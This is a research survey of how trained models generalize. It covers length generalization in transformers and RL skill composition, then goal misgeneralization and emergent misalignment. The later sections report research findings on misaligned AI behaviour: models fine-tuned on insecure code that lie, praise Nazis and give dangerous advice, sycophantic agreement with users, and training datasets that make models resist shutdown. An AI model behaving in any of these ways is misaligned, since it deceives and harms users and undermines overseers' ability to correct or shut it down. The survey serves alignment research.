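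A longer chain is both a new combination and a longer input. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tried to separate the two using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They sorted solutions by the shape of the calculation. For example, (2 + 3) × (9 − 7) and 2 × (9 − (3 + 1)) both use four numbers and equal 10, but the first has two balanced halves, while the second nests everything on the right.

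Models trained with rewards succeeded on shapes that were absent from training and on problems with more numbers. They learned shallow, balanced shapes first and remained weak on right-heavy ones, even compared with other shapes of the same depth. This may be because a model writing a right-heavy formula from left to right has to commit to the outer numbers before it has worked out the inner part. The networks that had to pick the correct arm of a star at the first step faced a similar problem.

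### New abilities or more frequent old ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that a model which knows separate functions for transforming strings of letters can learn through rewards to apply one to the result of another. If a model could already do this once in a hundred tries, rewards may only have made that success more frequent. Yuan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can do more than that, and describe their opponents as holding that it does little beyond changing how often a model uses strategies it already has.

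The usual test of whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time before reinforcement learning and 60% after it. With 50 tries, the earlier model also succeeds over 99% of the time, so the gap nearly disappears. Findings that the gap shrinks in this way as k increases are part of the evidence for the view that rewards only amplify abilities the model already had.

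Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in their biography experiment. For the model that had first trained on composite questions, the gap closed by 32 tries, so rewards had mostly amplified what it could already do. For the model that had first learned the separate skills, a clear gap remained even at 512 tries.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a transformer whose pretraining data the researchers knew completely. The model had learned simple rules for rewriting symbols, and the researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. It then solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more tries. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers, helped at first and then levelled off. Both methods learn from the model's own attempts, so the advantage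 of reinforcement learning can't come from better outside solutions.

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem that it never solves. A new ability therefore has to develop from answers that the model sometimes produces, either on that problem or on an easier one, and the difference between amplifying an ability and creating one is partly a matter of degree. *Select and Improve* (2026) shows how much can depend on the starting point, using problems that chain together several calculations in a finite field (a limited set of numbers with its own arithmetic). Rewards on chains of three to five calculations improved a model substantially if its supervised training had included chains of two. A model that had the separate skills but hadn't been trained on chains of two didn't improve at all.

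*Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. The length of the training problems may explain some of the difference. A model that has never linked two calculations may never get a chain of three right, and so never earn a reward. The data released by Yuan and colleagues include a reinforcement learning set at level 2, where the problems presumably nest only two functions, so a model is much more likely to get its first one right by chance.

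## Inputs longer than any seen in training

Training examples have a maximum length, but a rule for sorting or addition applies at every length. We therefore know the right answers for inputs far longer than those a network was trained on, and testing it on such inputs is the clearest way to check what rule it has learned.

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers with two attention layers to sort whole numbers. In most experiments, every training list had 16 different numbers. The network read the list and then wrote the numbers in order, so at each step it had to find the next larger one. The networks learned to sort 16 numbers perfectly, but only some could sort longer lists. All the networks had the same training data and differed only in the random initial values of their parameters.

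### Two ways to sort a list

Gatmiry and colleagues switched off the second attention layer in each trained network. Accuracy either stayed at about 100% or fell to about 0%, so the networks had found two kinds of solution.

*Single-stage* networks don't need the second layer. Their first attention layer selects a few numbers slightly larger than the current one, and later parts of the network apparently choose among them. In *two-stage* networks, the first layer usually finds the next number when it is close to the current one, and the second layer finds it when it is further away. The first layer seems to help the second by providing an upper limit, so the second searches only between the current number and that limit.

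In longer lists, the numbers are closer together. If they range from 1 to 128, the next larger number in a random list of 16 is exactly 1 higher about one time in eight. This happens half the time in a list of 64 and always in a list of 128. At eight times the training length, the first layer of a single-stage network had 8.7 candidates on average, compared with 3.1 in a two-stage network.

Single-stage networks can't sort 16 consecutive numbers, such as 40 to 55 in scrambled order, even though the training lists were also 16 numbers long. A random draw from 128 numbers produces such a list about once in 10¹⁸ tries, and training used about 246 million lists. Lists with less tightly clustered numbers are also uncommon at this length, so the two algorithms had nearly the same training loss.

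The researchers could control which algorithm the networks learned by changing the initialization. When the parameters of both layers started at the same scale, 0.01, 26% of the networks became two-stage. All of them did when the researchers raised the second layer's scale to 0.013, and none did when they raised the first layer's to 0.012 instead.

When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the advantage of using both layers reversed, and single-stage networks did better on longer lists. Two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow, but they handled repeated numbers better. Repeated numbers may be hard because attention adds up over copies. If the second-smallest number appears n times, the minimum needs an attention score at least log n higher to outweigh them. Whether the simpler or the more complex solution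 does better depends on which inputs each one gets wrong and whether those inputs become common at greater lengths.

### Short programs for a transformer

For some tasks, training may never find an algorithm that works at all lengths. To help predict which tasks these are, Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program describes the solution, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them. RASP-L is their programming language modelled on a transformer's operations.

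Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one layer. Programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

Counting passes the test because a short program can do it for sequences of any length. Given 2 and 5, the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. The program reads the two endpoints, checks whether the last number written is the final one, and otherwise adds 1. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly up to length 150. When all the training sequences had the same length, the transformers didn't generalize at all, presumably because a rule that works only at that length also fit the training data. The sorting networks had less opportunity to learn such a rule because they received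 no explicit information about position.

Parity, the task of saying whether a string of digits has an odd or even number of 1s, fails the test. A person can read the digits in turn and switch between "odd" and "even" at every 1, but this takes as many steps as there are digits. The transformers did no better than chance on strings five or more digits longer than those in training.

Zhou and colleagues don't claim that a trained network contains the RASP-L program. They use the language only to predict which tasks will work.

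### Changing how a sum is written

Networks also fail at ordinary addition when the numbers are longer than those in training, for two reasons. The network has to find the matching digits of the two numbers, which requires arithmetic on positions. It also has to write the leftmost digit first, even though that digit can depend on carries from the right.

Labeling each digit with a letter for its column solves the first problem. For example, 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7, and the network can match digits that share a letter. Writing the answer from right to left solves the second problem, because each new digit then depends only on one column and the carry from the previous one. The table compares these formats on sums longer than any in training.

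| Format | Answer to 54 + 37 | Random sums | Sums with the longest possible carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | a9b1 | Generalizes | Fails |
| Labels, answer reversed | b1a9 | Generalizes | Mostly generalizes |
| Labels, more long carries in training | a9b1 | Generalizes | Generalizes |

The first format works on random sums because long carries are rare in them. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the carry from the last column passes through the whole sum. A column passes on a carry this way only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A network that checks only a few columns to the right will therefore get nearly every random sum right. The last row of the table keeps the answer in its usual order but adds disambiguating examples, which are sums where this shortcut fails.

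### A guarantee for counting programs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They replaced RASP-L, which nobody had fully formalized, with an extension of the language C-RASP. At each position, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. For example, a program can check whether a string has more 1s than 0s by counting both and comparing the counts. No C-RASP program computes parity for strings of every length.

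The theorem is about an idealized learner that, for each length n, receives the correct outputs for all inputs of up to n/2 tokens. It chooses a transformer that fits them all and is nearly as simple as possible. Simplicity means few layers and attention heads, small parameters stored at low precision, and little attention between far-apart positions that depends only on the distance between them. The transformer must also work the same way wherever the input starts. If a C-RASP program defines the task, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on every input of up to n tokens.

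The proof is short in outline:

1. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms that the learner can choose.
2. Every wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some particular length.
3. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a mistake by each of them, only correct algorithms fit.

Real training doesn't include every short input, and gradient descent may not find the simplest fit. The theorem also doesn't give the length at which step 3 is complete.

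A second result explains why copying is hard. In the transformers covered by the guarantee, the first half of an input of length 2N can pass at most a constant multiple of log N bits to the second half. Checking that the second half repeats N arbitrary binary digits takes N bits. Copying is easier if no symbol repeats, because the network can find the last symbol it wrote in the input and copy the one that follows.

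In experiments with ordinary training, transformers learned 17 simple languages from strings of up to 50 symbols. They generalized to strings of 101 to 150 symbols on the 13 languages that have a program in extended C-RASP, and failed on the other four. One of those four involves a task that looks very easy, determining whether the last letter other than e is b. But finding the most recent item of some kind is hard to do by counting.

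*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether any given language of this finite-memory type is definable in C-RASP. The procedure's predictions matched the results for 125 languages, with training strings of up to 50 symbols and test strings of up to 500. The main results show the best successful run for each language, so they indicate what training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves.

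Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared C-RASP with six other theories of what transformers can do. They trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32, tested them on sizes up to 256, and counted a task as solved if any network succeeded. C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of 16 outcomes, more than any other theory. It wrongly predicted success on two versions of matching brackets with limited nesting. It also wrongly predicted failure at finding an earlier copy of the current symbol and reporting what came next. But the comparison used C-RASP without conditions on neighbouring positions, and Huang and colleagues had shown that adding them makes some tasks of this kind definable.

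### How long the training inputs must be

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) calculates what length of training strings is enough for a learner to get longer strings right. The learner sees every string up to that length, with the right answers, and picks the least complex rule that fits. For finite automata, machines that read one symbol at a time and remember only which of c states they are in, a length of 2c − 2 is enough. With ten states, that is 18 symbols, but the learner needs all of the more than half a million binary strings of up to 18 symbols.

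For C-RASP programs with one layer of counting, they proved that the required length grows at most with the square of the largest number in the program. They also found a bound for some programs with two layers. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proves bounds for idealized transformers with one or two layers, in which the effect of position is either local or repeats at regular intervals. For any long input, there is a short one with nearly the same proportions of different tokens. If two transformers' answers depend only on these proportions, and the transformers agree on short inputs, they will nearly agree on long ones too. The bounds are larger for transformers with larger parameters, and the one-layer bound also grows with the vocabulary and the accuracy required.

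In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that, for C-RASP programs with two or more layers, no procedure can compute from a program's size a training length that is always sufficient. They showed how to turn any system of whole-number equations into a C-RASP program that accepts some string only if the equations have a solution. A procedure for computing the training length would therefore also decide whether such equations are solvable, which mathematicians have proved impossible. This result concerns the worst case, and individual tasks such as comparing two counts may still need only short examples.

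They also proved that a bound does exist for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision. It grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and some tasks need strings that long. These transformers are weaker than C-RASP. For example, they can't compare the numbers of 1s and 0s in strings of every length.

### A few long strings or many short ones

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) calculate how the length and number of training strings trade off. They also assume fixed precision. Their training strings are random, and their transformers receive no information about position. Their learner guesses parameter values at random until it finds a transformer that fits all the examples. This method favours rules that many parameter settings produce.

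For N strings of up to K letters from an alphabet of s letters, the error on longer strings is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by N · a(K), where

$$a(K)=\Pr[\text{at least } C \text{ successes in } K \text{ tries}],$$

and each try succeeds with probability 1/s. To see where this comes from, imagine comparing the intended rule with the learned one as both read a string. The comparison passes through a chain of at most C stages, and each letter has at least a 1/s chance of moving it to the next stage. Only strings that reach the end of their chain are sure to reveal how the rules behave on long inputs.

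With a two-letter alphabet and C = 10, a(K) is 1/1,024 at K = 10 and about 0.59 at K = 20. Doubling the length therefore gives the same bound with about 600 times fewer strings, or about 300 times less text. Beyond that, extra length helps little because a(K) can't exceed 1.

Ordinary gradient training showed the same pattern. In one task, the network had to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, so "not yet" is almost always the right answer. A random string of 75 letters contains all of them about 92% of the time. When test strings were five times as long as the training strings, training on longer strings often reached the same accuracy with less total text. The theory predicts the shape of this trade-off, but its constants are too large to give realistic lengths for a particular model.

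*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) suggests another reason why some tasks are harder to extend to longer inputs than others. For one-layer transformers, it estimates what share of parameter settings solve a task exactly at length n. The share stays roughly constant for reporting the first symbol. It shrinks in proportion to 1/(n log n) for deciding which of two symbols is more common, and to 1/n³ for looking up the symbol at a given position, and it is zero for parity. Tasks whose share shrinks faster are also harder to extend. The analysis led to a model that avoids one source of error in the lookup task, and this change raised accuracy at ten times the training length from 60% to 85%.

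### Writing out the steps

A transformer that writes down intermediate results can read them back before predicting the next token, which splits a long calculation into many short ones. Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits of a parity problem and had the network write the label of each 1, followed by whether the count so far was odd or even. Most networks trained on strings of more than 35 digits solved strings of 50. But networks that could already find the most common symbol in a list did worse when they had to write steps that no short RASP-L program produces.

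With enough written steps, a suitable transformer can in principle carry out any computation. But Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that, with a fixed set of symbols and standard position encodings, the guarantee for longer inputs covers only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Transformers that write no steps are also limited to this class.

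Two operations cause the difficulty: returning to a particular place in a long text, and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues address the first by giving every place its own label. For the second, they have the network record both the old and the new value at each change. If a variable starts at 0, it is now 1 exactly when changes from 0 to 1 outnumber changes from 1 to 0, so the network can compare these counts without finding the last change. They proved that with an unlimited supply of labels, the guarantee covers every computation, though it still assumes an idealized learner.

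The same idea gives a way to compute parity without labels. The network alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer. With this format, transformers trained on inputs of up to 30 symbols generalized robustly to inputs of 60, but with a more ordinary format they failed. These results are from the three best runs for each format.

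### Length failures in language models

Altabaa and colleagues also gave 17 tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off. Each prompt described the task and included three solved examples. At the largest input size, 128, no model solved any task except checking whether all or any of the digits are 1 and checking whether a graph contains a particular link. None reliably identified which of two digits was more common, although small transformers trained on that task handled inputs eight times longer than their training examples. The pretrained models' training data are unknown, so some of these failures may not be failures of length generalization. The results also don't apply to models that are allowed to write out their reasoning.

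*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that pretraining made models better at finding a symbol and copying what comes after it, but retrieving and copying remained difficult when the symbol appeared more than once. Further training on the missing skill could restore generalization to the extent that the theory predicts.

Changes to the prompt can help as well. Kraus and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral Small and Llama 3.3) on logical formulas and on tracking objects as they change places. Adding numbered labels generally improved accuracy, especially on longer problems. In another test, the models read code that repeatedly reassigned variables and had to give the final values without writing any steps. All three did much better when a comment on each change gave the old and new values. These models are well behind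 the best current ones, so the gain may now be smaller.

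## When the rule to be learned is a way of behaving

Developers train models to pursue goals and behave in certain ways, as well as to do tasks such as sorting and addition. In both cases, several rules can fit the same training.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. At least three rules fit the behavior rewarded in training, and two tests can distinguish them.

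| Rule | Coin somewhere else | End wall that the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Go to the end wall | Runs past the coin | Stops at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Runs past the coin | Runs through the wall |

When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached it, so "keep moving right" describes its behaviour best. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, so two parts of the agent had learned different rules from the same levels.

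The agent's score can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Better skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They consider this more dangerous than a loss of skill because a capable agent can do more harm.

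While the coin never moves, "get the coin" and "keep moving right" agree on every training level, so ε is zero. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. ε was then below 2%, because running right still reaches some of those coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze, it kept heading for the corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

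In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the developers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training mazes were consistent with either goal.

### Insecure code and bad behaviour elsewhere

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws and weren't told about them. The resulting model also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

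The training answers fit both a narrow rule, "put flaws in code", and a broad one, "behave maliciously". *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues used two control datasets to find out what determined which rule the model learned.

| Dataset | Request | Answer | Broad misalignment on standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding task | Insecure code | Yes |
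| Secure | The same task | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | Insecure code | No |

The insecure and educational datasets have identical answers, so the code alone can't explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggested that only the insecure dataset implies a malicious author.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that training on the educational control data can also produce misaligned answers. When they trained GPT-4.1 on this data and framed the standard questions as preparation for a class, misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1%. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same framing, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%.

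They also mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful answers. The coding prompt in the table is a standard question with an instruction to write the answer as Python text.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code in training | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| With coding prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| With coding prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

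The helpful answers are disambiguating examples that count against "behave maliciously everywhere", but not against "behave maliciously when the conversation looks like coding", which is still much broader than "put flaws in code". The same thing happened when 20% of the training recipes were poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user who was bored on a road trip.

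These percentages depend on how researchers measure them. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that most studies use a few dozen questions or fewer, and that the rate changes with the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets using the same procedure and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception and flattery. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, so "behave maliciously" stands for several broad rules rather than one.

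### Why models learn the broad rule

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. If so, the effect should be weaker in a model with no safety training to lose. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave some harmful answers in a few narrow areas but wasn't generally misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version became after the same fine-tuning, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

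Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, propose instead that the model already has representations of malicious characters from pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment represented what they call a toxic persona. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

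In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. If a model already represents such a character, strengthening it may require less change than building a special rule for code. Wang and colleagues also rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad advice. The model became broadly misaligned even though a reward carries far less information than a written answer, which suggests that the broad rule was easy to learn.

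This is good evidence about how the misbehaviour works inside the model, but it doesn't fully explain why training produces the broad rule rather than the narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the view that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss. If so, the training objective at least slightly favours the broad one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that lower training loss usually went with more misalignment elsewhere. They then trained a model on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules, and found no run that learned the advice equally well but behaved much better on other questions. But they tried this with only one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule may be a weak way to find a narrow solution.

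The idea that the model picks up on an implied motive explains the educational control, but another result is harder to explain this way. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers are harmless, yet the model became somewhat misaligned, while popular tastes had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still associates the answers with malice, which is hard to check independently.

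These explanations could all be partly right. In a small experiment with artificial tasks, reported in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), earlier exposure to the misaligned version of a task affected how widely misbehaviour spread when the task was hard, but had little effect when it was easy. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and training methods.

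### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues proposed that asking for an unwanted trait during training can keep it from spreading. They rewrote the answers to mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them, and the model learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. An instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

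Let x be the prompt, y the training answer and s the added instruction. The penalty for an example changes from

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\quad\text{to}\quad -\log p_\theta(y\mid s,x).$$

The rule "speak Spanish only when told to" is wrong on every original example, because no prompt includes that instruction. Adding the instruction makes the rule right on every example, and the model already follows it before fine-tuning. For each correct token, the loss pushes the token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the instruction raises p for a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so most of what the model still has to learn is to write in capitals. Tan and colleagues similarly explain that training puts less pressure on the model to change in general when a trait is expected.

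But "always speak Spanish" still fits the training examples. None of them shows what to do without the instruction, so ε between the two rules is zero, and the method relies on the model's tendency to stay as it was. A second experiment added disambiguating examples. Half the answers were in Spanish, with the instruction, and half were in French, without it. "Always speak Spanish" is wrong on the French half, and the model reliably answered in French when the instruction was absent.

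The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code, cheating at tasks or unpopular tastes became much less misaligned when their training examples included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code. An instruction that described subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar one that didn't mention the errors did not.

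Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea on four other problems. One was an ordinary shortcut in restaurant reviews. Training reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings, and the others always had low ones. An instruction to rate ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut on test reviews with the opposite pattern. Instructions about an unrelated feature, such as shoe size, did much worse.

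Another problem was flattery. The training data showed a model agreeing with users whose arithmetic solutions were always correct, so the data fit both "agree with the user" and "agree when the user is right". Telling the model during training to behave as if the user's solution was correct made it less likely to accept wrong solutions later. Changing "behave" to "respond" in that instruction removed much of the benefit.

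Instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally worked better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, the initial model did not follow the instructions, so this way of predicting which would work failed. Developers also have to know which behaviour to name. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, the method made the model more likely to show the behaviour when asked. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the method becomes less effective with longer training. Both papers covered only fine-tuning on written answers, not reinforcement learning.

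The main weakness arises because the training objective leaves some of the model's behavior unspecified. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked its name in the format of those 90 answers, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. When they added an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, nine of ten models almost never claimed to be Hitler. Repeating the instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Telling the models *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the claim back in some of them.

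*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts recover more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce internal activations closer to those of the training instruction. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than text similarity did. Training a model on its own answers can help. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time under the exact training instruction and never under the related prompts the researchers tried. After training on another model's answers, the rate under the exact instruction was about 22%.

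### Predicting how behaviour will generalize

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model whose failure they could predict. They labelled the same multiple-choice questions either A or B and trained a small language model to mix two policies. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The model chose each policy about half the time.

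Reinforcement learning on only the questions labelled A then raised accuracy on those questions from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the questions, but it no longer behaved as Bob.

In their mathematical version, policy i has weight wᵢ and average training reward rᵢ, and training adjusts only the weights to maximize

$$\sum_i w_i r_i.$$

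The weight of any policy that earns less than the highest reward shrinks to zero. If several policies tie for the highest reward, those that started with more weight increase their lead over the others, even if they behave much worse outside training. The initial weights therefore act as the inductive bias. Barzdukas and colleagues planted these policies deliberately, so their experiment proves that such failures can happen but not that they are common.

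For naturally learned traits, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relation between behaviour inside and outside the training domain. They fine-tuned five models on, for example, unsafe medical advice and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other subjects. If p is the rate on medical questions and q the rate on another subject, then approximately

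$$\Phi^{-1}(q)=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. With invented values α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that is unsafe on 50% of medical questions would be unsafe on 31% of the others, and one at 90% would reach 61%.

Models of different sizes and families often lay close to the same line. When the researchers fitted the line without one model and used it to predict that model's rates, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. There were exceptions, such as one pair of subjects for which one model had a slope of 0.16 while the others' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

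When changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay made the unwanted behaviour spread less, it was mostly because the model had learned less of it. Training just three of the last layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice to other domains for the same amount learned in the training domain. A narrower solution therefore exists, even though Zhang and colleagues' learning schedules hadn't found one. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference.

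Developers can use such a line only if they already know which trait to measure. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict side effects before any training. They averaged a model's activations over the training examples, added the average to its activations on test questions and observed how the answers changed. The datasets looked harmless but shifted the model's stated favourites.

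| Favourite | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted the right direction in three cases, badly underestimated the size of one and predicted the wrong direction for New York City. The researchers also tried a range of strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, which makes the predictions look better than they would if the strength had been fixed in advance.

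Few examples of such side effects existed until *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to collect 6,575 datasets. Training a model on any of them changes one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if in the 19th century. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The search used a small model, and 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested. The share was 53% among datasets whose effects three AI judges had all failed to predict.

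The team then asked machine learning researchers to read a selection of 64 datasets and choose the behaviour each would produce. The analysis compared 21 people with a frontier language model.

| Counted as correct | People | Frontier model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight behaviours that the dataset produced | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| Only the behaviour that the search had aimed for | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

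The second row is the better comparison because about 67% of the datasets made models resist shutdown. Anyone who always gave that answer would have scored about 67% in the first row, more than the people did. The frontier model usually gave that answer when it missed the target behaviour, but the model's 57% in the second row is still far above both guessing and the human score. However, the participants chose from a list of eight behaviours, and a developer checking a new dataset has no such list. Some datasets also failed to produce the same effect when the researchers repeated the training.
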